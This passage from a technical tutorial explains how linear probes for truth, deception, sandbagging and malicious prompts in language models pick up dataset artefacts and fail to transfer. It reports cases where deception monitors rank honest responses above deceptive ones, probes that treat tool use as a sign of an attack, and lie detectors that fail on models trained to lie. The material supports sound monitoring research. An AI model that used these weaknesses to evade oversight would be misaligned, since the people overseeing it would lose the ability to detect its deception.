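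With up to a million labelled statements, probes on these truth pairs had an AUROC of 0.82 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.944 for one with 72 billion. Probes on the harmful requests also improved with model size. If the probes detected only individual words, larger models should have offered little advantage, as in Tayebi Arasteh's study of clinical evidence. But larger models may also represent subtle artefacts more clearly, so the trend doesn't prove that the probes detect truth or harm.

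### Traces of the editor

Hand-editing thousands of texts takes a long time, so researchers usually have a language model do it, which can introduce new artefacts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, tended to include answers in the questions it rewrote. GPT-4o's edits often contain slightly wrong English, such as "How to make a bread". If a researcher trained a probe on original harmful prompts and GPT-4o's harmless versions of them, harmlessness would again be perfectly confounded with editing, and the probe could learn to detect awkward English instead.

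Having the same model write both requests in each pair helps, but the model may still write harmful and harmless requests differently. Wu and Wei found that when only one request in a pair contained "never", it was the harmful one in 13,896 more pairs than the harmless one. When only one contained "own", it was the harmless one in 14,815 more pairs. A rule based on "never" alone would label only about 51% of requests correctly, but a probe can combine hundreds of such small clues.

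They looked for these words while Claude was still writing, using a program that counted the pairs in which each word appeared on only one side. When a word's surplus on one side reached 30 pairs, the program added it to a list of words to use on the other side. The program updated this list every minute. Afterwards, Wu and Wei edited some of the remaining one-sided pairs, which reduced the surplus for "never" to 7,377 and for "own" to 5,988.

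Some of their other rules could introduce clues to the label. They rejected any pair whose harmful request contained words such as "fake", "hack" or "steal", so that the probe couldn't rely on obvious vocabulary. But they describe no such ban for the harmless requests. If "fake" can appear only in harmless requests, the probe can use it to identify them.

Counting words also misses clues that depend on how words relate to each other. Wu and Wei found one in their truth pairs by training a classifier on single statements, without showing it the other statement in each pair. It had an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about a person's given name, because the correct answer is spelled like part of the full name. For example, "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" is more plausible than the same sentence with "Angelo". Wu and Wei left these statements in the test set, so part of the probes'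 success on truth may come from matching names.

A researcher can run the same check on any edited dataset by training a text classifier on single items, with both members of each pair kept together in either the training set or the test set. For truth pairs like Wu and Wei's, the classifier should score near chance. For harmful requests it may score higher for legitimate reasons, so she has to check whether it relies on words like "bomb", which are part of what makes a request harmful, or words like "never", which are not.

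A researcher should also check that each edit changed the intended property. When Wu and Wei had a model judge every request separately, it disagreed with the intended label in 5.26% of pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. They kept these pairs, arguing that a harmful request with one noun changed is still harmful.

A researcher can measure the effect of editing itself by making sham edits, which go through the same procedure without changing the property being studied. For example, GPT-4o could replace "bomb" with "grenade" as well as with "bread". If the harmless replacements lower the probe's score by 18 points on average and the harmful ones lower it by 15, only about 3 points of the drop can come from removing the harm. Wang and colleagues report no sham edits, so the small drop after their harmless replacements could be partly or wholly due to GPT-4o's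 odd phrasing.

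## Testing a probe on other datasets

An edited dataset still contains versions of the researcher's original texts, but she can also test her probe on texts that other people collected for other purposes. If the probe trained on the encyclopedia and the quiz site learned truth, it should also rank true newspaper statements above false ones. That ranking would be unexpected if the probe had only learned to recognise quiz prose, because all the new statements are newspaper prose. Researchers use the term "transfer" for a probe's performance on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

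### The transfer matrix

A researcher who has several datasets for the same property can train a probe on each one and test every probe on all of them. The results form a matrix with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal holds the usual scores, measured on held-out examples from the training dataset.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) builds such matrices for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It uses three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In RepE, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In Role, the model plays characters who deceive. In MASK, an answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the model's estimated belief. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model.

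| Trained on | Tested on RepE | Tested on Role | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Entries in the same column are the easiest to compare because they share a test set. The diagonal entry is the ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the target dataset itself. Suppose the researcher's probe has an AUROC of 0.60 on newspaper statements. If a probe trained on newspaper statements has 0.95, hers has missed most of the available signal. If that probe has only 0.62, hers has found nearly all of it. One way to express this is

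$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{transfer} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With a floor of 0.5, the share is 22% in the first case and 83% in the second. In Kumar's matrix, the Role probe recovers 55% of the ceiling on RepE, while the RepE probe recovers nothing on Role. Transfer often differs between the two directions, so researchers should test both.

A probe tested on another dataset should at least beat chance. A more demanding baseline is a text classifier trained on the same source dataset and tested on the same target, which shows how well a probe could transfer using vocabulary alone. The classifier must receive all the text that the model received. Kumar's honest and deceptive RepE examples differ only in the system prompt, so a classifier that included the prompt should separate them easily. The TF-IDF baseline had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, so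 it presumably left the prompt out. The probe's large lead over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects anything more than the prompt.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose the researcher's probe labels only half of the newspaper statements correctly, although a probe trained on newspaper statements labels 90% correctly. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Her probe relied on an artefact, such as quiz phrasing, that newspaper text lacks.
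- Newspaper prose shifts every score, so the old threshold is in the wrong place.
- The datasets label different properties. The newspaper's "false" statements may be claims that it later corrected, including some that were true when it printed them.
- The model represents truth along one direction in encyclopedia prose and along another in newspaper prose.

Three further measurements are enough to tell any two of these apart.

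| Measurement | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the newspaper statements | High | Misplaced threshold |
| AUROC after relabelling the newspaper statements by the original definition | Low before, high after | Different properties |
| Accuracy on original-style texts in which the artefact no longer matches the label | Low | Artefact |
| The same | High, while AUROC on the relabelled newspaper statements stays low | Different representation |

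The last conclusion is the weakest, because it holds only if the test controlled for the right artefact. A probe that ignores length may still rely on vocabulary. The first measurement is impossible on test sets with only one class, such as those Wang and colleagues used for harmful requests.

Kumar's results show how a probe can seem not to transfer because two datasets define their labels differently. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" RepE examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probe detected these examples as well as it detected the actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 for the largest model. So the probe can't be detecting the false answer. It could be detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar notes, or simply the instruction. In MASK, the label depends on what the model answers, so there is no particular reason to expect a RepE probe to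 work there.

Kumar also tested whether the low transfer scores came from the choice of layer, since each probe used the layer that suited its own training dataset. Switching to the layer that suited the test dataset lowered the average AUROC slightly, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the largest. Kumar concludes that the model represents the kinds of deception along different directions. The test rules out a simple mismatch of layers but not artefacts, because a probe that learned the wording of the RepE prompts would fail on MASK at any layer.

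### When datasets share an artefact

A high transfer score can also be misleading. Suppose the researcher tests her probe on true statements from a second encyclopedia and false ones from a second quiz site. In the two-coordinate example, source and truth agree in the new dataset as they did in the old one, so the probe is again 99.9% accurate. The new statements have different authors and perhaps different topics, but they were collected in the same way. Testing on more such pairs of websites would repeat the error.

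Lie detection has a similar problem with system prompts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* contains 8,916 answers from three models. Half come from an ordinary assistant and half from personas who reject basic facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth. The system prompt alone is enough to identify the false answers, as it is in the training data for several earlier probes, which used prompts telling the model to be honest or deceptive. A probe could transfer from those datasets to this one by recognising unusual system prompts.

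To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers to each question after the same persona prompt. They took the true answer from the ordinary assistant and inserted it as though the persona had given it. Many of the eight earlier probes failed on the personas, especially in this version.

A test set is even more informative if the artefact and the property would give opposite labels. In one of the paper's other tests, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square ones. A probe that detects compliance rather than truth will therefore rank the wrong answer above the correct one. Each of the eight earlier probes failed this test or one of two similar ones, in which truth conflicted with the likelihood of the answer or with a persona's beliefs.

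### The early dispute about truth probes

An early dispute about truth probes centred on reversed artefacts. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to recognise true statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". Someone who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false. The failure suggested that the probes had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data.

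In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on small datasets, each with a single template and topic. One dataset contains statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and another contains the same statements negated with "not". In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly within each dataset, but the direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. For example, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

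Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models, or the earlier layers of a model, may represent something less abstract than truth, such as a close association between two words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies that Paris is in France, so close association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones.

Similarly, a probe that used probability would do very well on plain statements but rank many negated ones backwards. In the largest model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, it was 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

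As in the two-coordinate example, the model may still represent truth despite a reversal like this. Marks and Tegmark conclude that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. They tested simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were likely to understand, so their conclusion may not extend to harder material.

### Separating style, topic and corpus

Mishra and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, using their 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the right and wrong versions of each question in the textbook style and three others, for a total of 4,000 texts. They trained probes on the textbook style and tested them on held-out questions in the other three.

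To test transfer across topics, they used 351 questions that other researchers had each labelled with one of 15 medical specialties. They trained on seven specialties and tested on the other eight, using five random splits of the specialties. To test transfer across corpora, they ran the textbook probes on MMLU-medical and on MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table gives the average AUROC across four models.

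| Test data | AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style, held-out questions | 0.775 | |
| Patient's wording | 0.728 | 0.05 |
| Internet slang | 0.696 | 0.08 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 0.14 |
| New specialties | 0.753 | 0.03 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The average drop for style was 0.095, less than half the drop for MedMCQA. The drop for new specialties is measured against a separate baseline of 0.784. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely stable across style and specialty but fails under some changes of corpus.

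This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each style, but for the other corpora they kept the layer that had done best on textbook statements. Using the stricter rule for style too raises its average drop to 0.160, which is larger than the drop for MMLU-medical but smaller than the one for MedMCQA.

Thresholds were much less stable than rankings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best threshold on the probe's probability was 0.64 for textbook statements, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for internet slang. A hospital that set its threshold on textbook prose would need to reset it for each style of writing.

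### Why MedMCQA was harder

MedMCQA questions are short, while MedQA questions usually describe a patient at length. To find out whether this explained the drop, Mishra and colleagues had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into descriptions of patients. The average question grew from 14 words to 58, but the answers stayed the same. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 on the original MedMCQA. A test of only 100 questions can't rule out a small effect of format, but format can't account for most of the drop. The researchers suspect that the wrong answers in MedMCQA are the cause, perhaps because the question writers made them more tempting.

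When Claude rewrote the same 100 items completely, including the answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.727. Claude had also written the probe's training texts, and it tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that used only word count had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA. The probe may therefore have succeeded on the rewritten items partly because they share this length difference with the training texts, and failed on the original items partly because they lack it.

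Mishra and colleagues argue that none of their comparisons depends on length, because they built the inputs to every condition by the same procedure. But the probe learned from answers that Claude had written, while MedMCQA has its original answers. They also point out that a probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers has an AUROC of 0.653, while word count scores 0.52 on those answers. This shows that length is not the whole signal. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.775 on Claude's versions, which suggests that rewriting made the task easier.

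Their test on questions from real patients is better evidence that something other than length transfers. They collected 84 medical questions from Reddit and paired each with a correct claim and a minimally edited wrong one, so that word count scored only 0.51. The textbook probes had AUROCs of 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller models. A researcher could measure how much length contributes on MedMCQA by making the correct and wrong answers in Claude's version equally long and retesting the same probes.

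### Deception probes and reversed rankings

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In a replication posted on a forum in 2026, an independent author recalculated nine of the published values exactly from the released scores. The author then built new probes for five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the original datasets:

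- role-play, with 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues
- insider trading, with 80 honest and 91 deceptive dialogues
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, with 512 honest and 420 deceptive dialogues

On held-out dialogues from the training dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across all 30 transfers between different datasets, six per model, the average was 0.468.

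This average is close to chance, but the probes trained on role-play scored well below chance on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. An AUROC of 0.157 means that if we pick one honest and one deceptive response at random, the probe gives the honest one the higher deception score 84.3% of the time. A monitor that flagged the highest scores would mostly flag honest responses. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but we would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to do this.

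Averaging hides reversals because values below 0.5 cancel values above it. Two transfers with AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two transfers at chance. In the replication, the five transfers from role-play to sandbagging average 0.208, and the other 25 average about 0.52. In Kumar's matrices, the AUROC from RepE to MASK was 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 from the smallest model to the largest, but the average over all six transfers was between 0.42 and 0.58 in every model. Researchers should therefore report the whole matrix.

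The replication doesn't establish why the rankings reversed. The role-play data consists of free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers, so the author suspects that format contributed. On held-out sandbagging responses, the probes had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 even for the smallest model, which also suggests that they were detecting an easy artefact.

The labels may also be a problem, because the 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses and the smaller models only processed them. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging because the large model gave it deliberately. A model with 1 billion parameters may not know the right answer, so its hidden states may contain nothing that corresponds to the label.

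The author cautions that the results don't disprove the original findings, because the replication didn't test the 70-billion-parameter model. The caution is reasonable given how differently the two larger LLaMA-2 models represented "larger" and "smaller". But using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem, since Kumar found an AUROC of 0.147 in a 27-billion-parameter model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lying, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Both kinds of probe did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

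### How far from 0.5 is surprising?

When two classes differ greatly in format, their hidden states differ along many directions, so even an arbitrary direction may separate them to some extent, with an AUROC that falls above or below 0.5 by luck. An AUROC of 0.273 is therefore weaker evidence of a real relationship between the probe's direction and the labels than a comparison with random scores would suggest. That comparison assumes that each response gets an independent random score, in which case the AUROC for 420 deceptive and 512 honest responses would usually fall within about 0.04 of 0.5.

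Noël showed this with probes for evaluation awareness, whose directions depended heavily on how he framed the task text. About 27% of the variance in these directions was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the wording of the evaluation prompt, and 32% to the wording of the deployment prompt. The different directions could still score well on the Situational Awareness Dataset, where even a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993.

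To measure how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël took 204 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the hidden states for the two prompts in pair $i$, the ordinary probe direction is the average of $a_i - b_i$. He instead computed

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly 1 or −1. This scrambles which prompt in each pair indicates an evaluation, so the direction no longer has any consistent meaning. For four models and two ways of laying out the prompts, the scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The published score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.190, measured as the distance of AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Scrambled directions reached 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other.

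The deception replication could use the same control by shuffling the role-play labels, retraining the probes many times and testing them on sandbagging. If the shuffled probes often had AUROCs near 0.2 or 0.8, the reversal could be an accident. All five models reversed in the same direction, but this is only moderate evidence against an accident. Five fair coins all land the same way up once in 16 tries, and the models are less independent than coins because they come from only two families and processed the same text.

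More test examples will not make up for relying on one prompt. Noël estimated how reliably such scores distinguish between models by using the formula

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{R}{kn}}$$

Here $M$ is the variance due to stable differences between models, $k$ is the number of framings, and $n$ is the number of sets of test items. The variances $F$ and $I$ measure how much the comparison between models changes with the framing and with the items, and $R$ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only stable differences between models. With one framing and one set of items, reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it to only 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates come from four models and are rough, but in two other model families the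 framing also mattered more than the items.

### Probes for remaining output length

In the comparisons so far, the datasets may not label the same property. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many more tokens a model will write before its answer ends. This number, by contrast, has the same definition in every dataset.

Two of their seven datasets are synthetic and contain instructions to count up or down between zero and a given number. The other five contain natural-language questions, including school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions that require reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and problems with long worked solutions (OpenThoughts). The probes predict a number, so the researchers measured their average error in tokens. The floor is the error from always guessing the median of the test dataset. The table gives the results for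 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Trained on | Count up | Count down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the median | 117.8 | 117.8 | 70.2 | 172.5 | 187.8 |
| Count up | 35.1 | 99.2 | 101.2 | 228.9 | 280.0 |
| Count down | 183.8 | 4.1 | 87.8 | 236.4 | 278.6 |
| GSM8K | 130.9 | 149.7 | 38.8 | 164.3 | 199.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 105.0 | 119.0 | 63.6 | 121.5 | 147.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 100.4 | 101.0 | 107.9 | 133.1 | 136.7 |

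Across three models, probes trained on natural language beat the floor in 29 of 44 transfers, including 10 of 18 to the counting tasks. Probes trained on counting beat it in only 2 of 28 transfers, both from counting up to counting down, and in none of the 22 to natural language.

A probe that beats the floor may still fall far short of the ceiling. On Llama, the OpenThoughts probe recovers 77% of the difference between floor and ceiling on MMLU-Pro, and the MMLU-Pro probe recovers 79% on OpenThoughts. But the OpenThoughts probe recovers only 21% on counting up, and it does worse than the floor on GSM8K. GSM8K was the hardest target overall, and probes trained on other natural-language datasets succeeded on it in 2 of 6 attempts.

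Some of the failures may be due to the use of average error, which depends on the size of the predictions as well as their order, much as accuracy depends on a threshold. A probe that ranked every position correctly but always predicted 200 tokens too many could still have a higher average error than a baseline that always predicts the median. Reporting a rank correlation as well would distinguish such a probe from one that ranked positions badly.

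Merzouk and colleagues attribute the difference between counting and natural language to the probe's training data. In a counting task, the number in the prompt determines the length of the answer, which is another case of perfect confounding. A probe can therefore use any direction that varies with that number, even if the direction has nothing to do with length in other tasks. Natural-language questions have many structures, so a probe needs a direction that predicts length across all of them.

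The amount of training data is a less likely explanation. Each counting dataset has 301 training answers, while some of the natural-language datasets have thousands. But the OpenThoughts probe for Llama had only about 500 training answers, because the researchers discarded those longer than 1,024 tokens. It still beat the floor on both counting tasks and on MMLU-Pro.

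## Training probes on several datasets

The output-length probes that transferred best were trained on questions with many structures. A researcher can get similar variety by pooling datasets. The researcher with the encyclopedia and the quiz site might add labelled statements from a newspaper, a school exam and a fact-checking website, hoping that each dataset has different artefacts.

### How pooling weakens an artefact

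Suppose the researcher pools $K$ datasets of equal size. As in the two-coordinate example, the truth signal is $h_1 = z + e_1$. Each dataset also has its own artefact, which always agrees with the label and has its own coordinate. That coordinate is $3z$ plus noise for statements from that dataset and only noise for all other statements.

Each artefact now helps on only one of the $K$ datasets and adds noise to the score on the others. Linear discriminant analysis therefore gives it a weight of $3/K$, while the weight on $h_1$ remains 1. Accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{1 + 9/K})$ on held-out statements from the pooled datasets and $\Phi(1/\sqrt{1 + 9/K})$ on a new dataset with none of their artefacts.

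| Training data | Weight on each artefact | Accuracy on the same datasets | Accuracy on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset | 3 | 99.9% | 62.4% |
| 5 datasets, different artefacts | 0.6 | 95.3% | 72.5% |
| 40 datasets, different artefacts | 0.075 | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| 40 datasets, one shared artefact | 3 | 99.9% | 62.4% |

When the datasets have different artefacts, both accuracies approach 84.1%, the highest the truth signal allows. A lower score on the training datasets can therefore be a good sign. Pooling works much faster if an artefact reverses between datasets. Two datasets of equal size with opposite pairings of source and truth form a crossed design, and the probe's weight on the source drops to zero.

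The last row shows how pooling fails. If all 40 datasets take their true statements from edited prose and their false ones from quiz players, the probe learns the same thing it would have learned from one dataset. Researchers don't have to identify the artefacts in advance, but they need some reason to think the datasets don't all share one.

More examples of the same kind don't help either. One of the eight earlier probes that failed tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* was trained on 129,776 responses.

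### A truthfulness probe from 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether training on a variety of datasets improves truth probes. They first trained a logistic regression probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat using only TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark for training such probes. The probe was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA answers but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets.

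They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences. Average accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for a probe that uses the difference between the two class averages. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8%.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding tasks generally raised accuracy, but using 800 examples per dataset instead of ten made little difference. This fits the calculation above, in which an artefact's weight depends on the number of datasets, not their size.

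When the training data also included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression reached 79.1%. The largest gain was on XSum's news summaries, from 64.0% to 90.2%. XSum may have a strong artefact that a probe can learn only from XSum, or errors in summaries may look different from errors elsewhere.

The datasets may also share an artefact. Many had no wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false ones, while the correct answers came from the original datasets. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4-turbo's writing in one task and used this in another. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because multiple-choice datasets supply their own wrong answers. The class-average probe still averaged 67.9% on the three sentence-completion datasets, which are presumably multiple-choice.

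Liu and colleagues conclude that a universal truthfulness direction may exist. The evidence supports a direction that works across many tasks, but it does not show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from detecting truth.

### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

With several datasets, a researcher can also estimate how a probe will do on one it has never seen. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation has four steps:

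1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

A random split of the pooled data puts examples from every dataset into both the training and test sets, so each dataset's artefacts appear in both.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares random five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation for probes that detect malicious prompts. It pools 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, emails with hidden instructions for the model, and ordinary user requests. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.996 with random folds and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out. Across four models, the difference was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

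After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. Recognising one of these datasets is enough to tell its prompts' label, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its hidden state 89.1% of the time. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes.

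David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the comparison on the same model with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. With a random split, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, five types of probe had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. The gap was larger when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in the random split but an average of 38.9% in the seven held-out datasets, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each one.

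Accuracy depended more on the held-out dataset than on the type of probe. The linear probe classified 97.5% of SafeGuard correctly but only 21.7% of AgentDojo. All five probes flagged as attacks more than 97% of the harmless conversations in APIGen-MT, in which a model uses tools over several turns. The probes may have learned to treat tool use as a sign of an attack, because much of the tool use in the other datasets came with attacks.

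Single-class datasets are harder to score, because AUROC needs both classes. Pooling the scores from all the held-out datasets supplies both, but the scores come from different probes and may be on different scales. One type of probe in the 29-dataset study had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but 0.747 after pooling. David and Fomin instead rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared set of harmless prompts. This gives every malicious dataset an AUROC, but the two classes again come from different sources.

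Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can also overestimate how well a probe generalizes if the remaining datasets resemble the one held out. Fomin's probes caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out each dataset separately, but 44.6% when he held out both together. Part of this drop may instead come from a lack of training data, since removing both datasets leaves few examples of plain harmful requests.

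### Finding features that depend on one dataset

The probes from leave-one-dataset-out also show which features owe their weight to a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ when a probe trains on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, Fomin defines the feature's retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that no single dataset matters much. A negative value means that removing some dataset reverses the feature's sign.

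Fomin measured retention for features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 had retention below 0.5. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could replace them. So the measure identifies suspicious features but doesn't show that they cause the poor transfer.

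He also tried seven ways to improve transfer, and none closed the gap. Giving more weight to small datasets lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Erasing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered it by 1.75 points, while erasing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some loss from erasing the dataset directions is unsurprising, since most of the datasets had only one class.

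### Typos and added instructions

A linear probe trained on 29 pooled datasets caught fewer malicious prompts when they contained typos. David and colleagues made about three small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or changing the final punctuation. With the random split and the threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the edits and 85.4% after. Most of the edits were near the end of the prompt, close to the token whose hidden state the probe used.

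Training on prompts with random typos raised the share to 93.8%. This applies the same principle as pooling, since the typos now vary independently of the label. Similarly, Kumar found that deception probes trained on four writing styles also worked on styles not in their training data, whereas probes trained only on neutral text failed after trivial changes. In both cases, the researcher has to know which feature to vary.

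A second remedy doesn't require this knowledge. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the prompt and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of that text. The probe then detected 98.7% of malicious prompts with typos, and its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy on clean prompts rose from 77.5% to 81.5%.

The content of the added text can also matter. David and Fomin tested instructions to classify the prompt, using 13 datasets and three models. Asking Llama to label the prompt "malicious" or "benign" raised AUROC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points, while asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" raised it by 3.6. The benefit seems to come from the request to classify, not from naming the property.

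### Whitening

A researcher with only one dataset can still change the scale of its hidden states. The penalty formula of Holstege and colleagues showed that probes can favour an artefact simply because it accounts for a lot of the variance. Whitening removes this advantage. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, we can write it as $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions of variation and $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each one. The whitened hidden state is

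$$\tilde h = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (h - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Multiplying by $U^\top$ measures the state along the directions of variation, and $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each measurement by its standard deviation. All the new coordinates have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the penalty treats them equally. The probe's choice between them then depends on how well they separate the classes.

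Holstege and colleagues prove how far this helps in a simple case, with one coordinate for the property, one for the artefact and more noise coordinates than examples. The property and artefact have equal signal-to-noise ratios, but the artefact can be on any scale. From their result, the property's contribution to a whitened max-margin probe's score, divided by the artefact's, is

$$\frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

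Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, relative to a signal of 1 or −1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between artefact and label. If the two agree in 90% of examples, $\rho$ is 0.8. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the property contributes 46 times as much as the artefact. With $\sigma = 1$, it contributes only 1.7 times as much, and as agreement approaches 100%, the two contributions become equal. Whitening therefore works best when the hidden states represent the property clearly and the data contains examples where the artefact and label disagree.

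It would not change the probes in the two-coordinate example, because linear discriminant analysis finds the same boundary whatever the scale of the coordinates.

On the bird classification task, whitening gained 13.5 points over unscaled data and 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each coordinate separately. Standardisation, which researchers often apply to hidden states before probing, was therefore about 10 points worse than leaving the data unscaled. Whitening also helped significantly with classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the artefact, but it did not help significantly on MultiNLI. These tests used an image network and BERT, so they are only indirect evidence about probes on current language models.

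Whitening requires no labels for the artefact, but it relies on the artefact having more variance than the property. It also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred texts, some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them greatly amplifies noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjust the estimated variances before rescaling.

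### Worst-group training

If the researcher can label the artefact in every training example, she can use those labels directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) divides the data into groups, one for each combination of task label and artefact, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathrm{loss}_i(\theta)$$

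where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. In the two-coordinate example with 95% agreement, any weight on the source would help the majority groups and hurt the exceptions. The best solution gives it no weight, and accuracy is 84.1% in every group. Under perfect confounding, the groups of exceptions are empty, so the method can't help.

Worst-group training can also fail when the model fits all its training examples perfectly, because the loss is then zero in every group and no group is worst. In experiments where this happened, it did no better on new data than ordinary training. With strong regularisation, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. These experiments trained whole networks, but linear probes often fit their training data perfectly too.

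There is less evidence for probes on frozen hidden states. Fomin discusses worst-group training but does not run it. A closely related method, deep feature reweighting, trains a linear probe on equal numbers of examples from each group. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening improved this method further on the bird task but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

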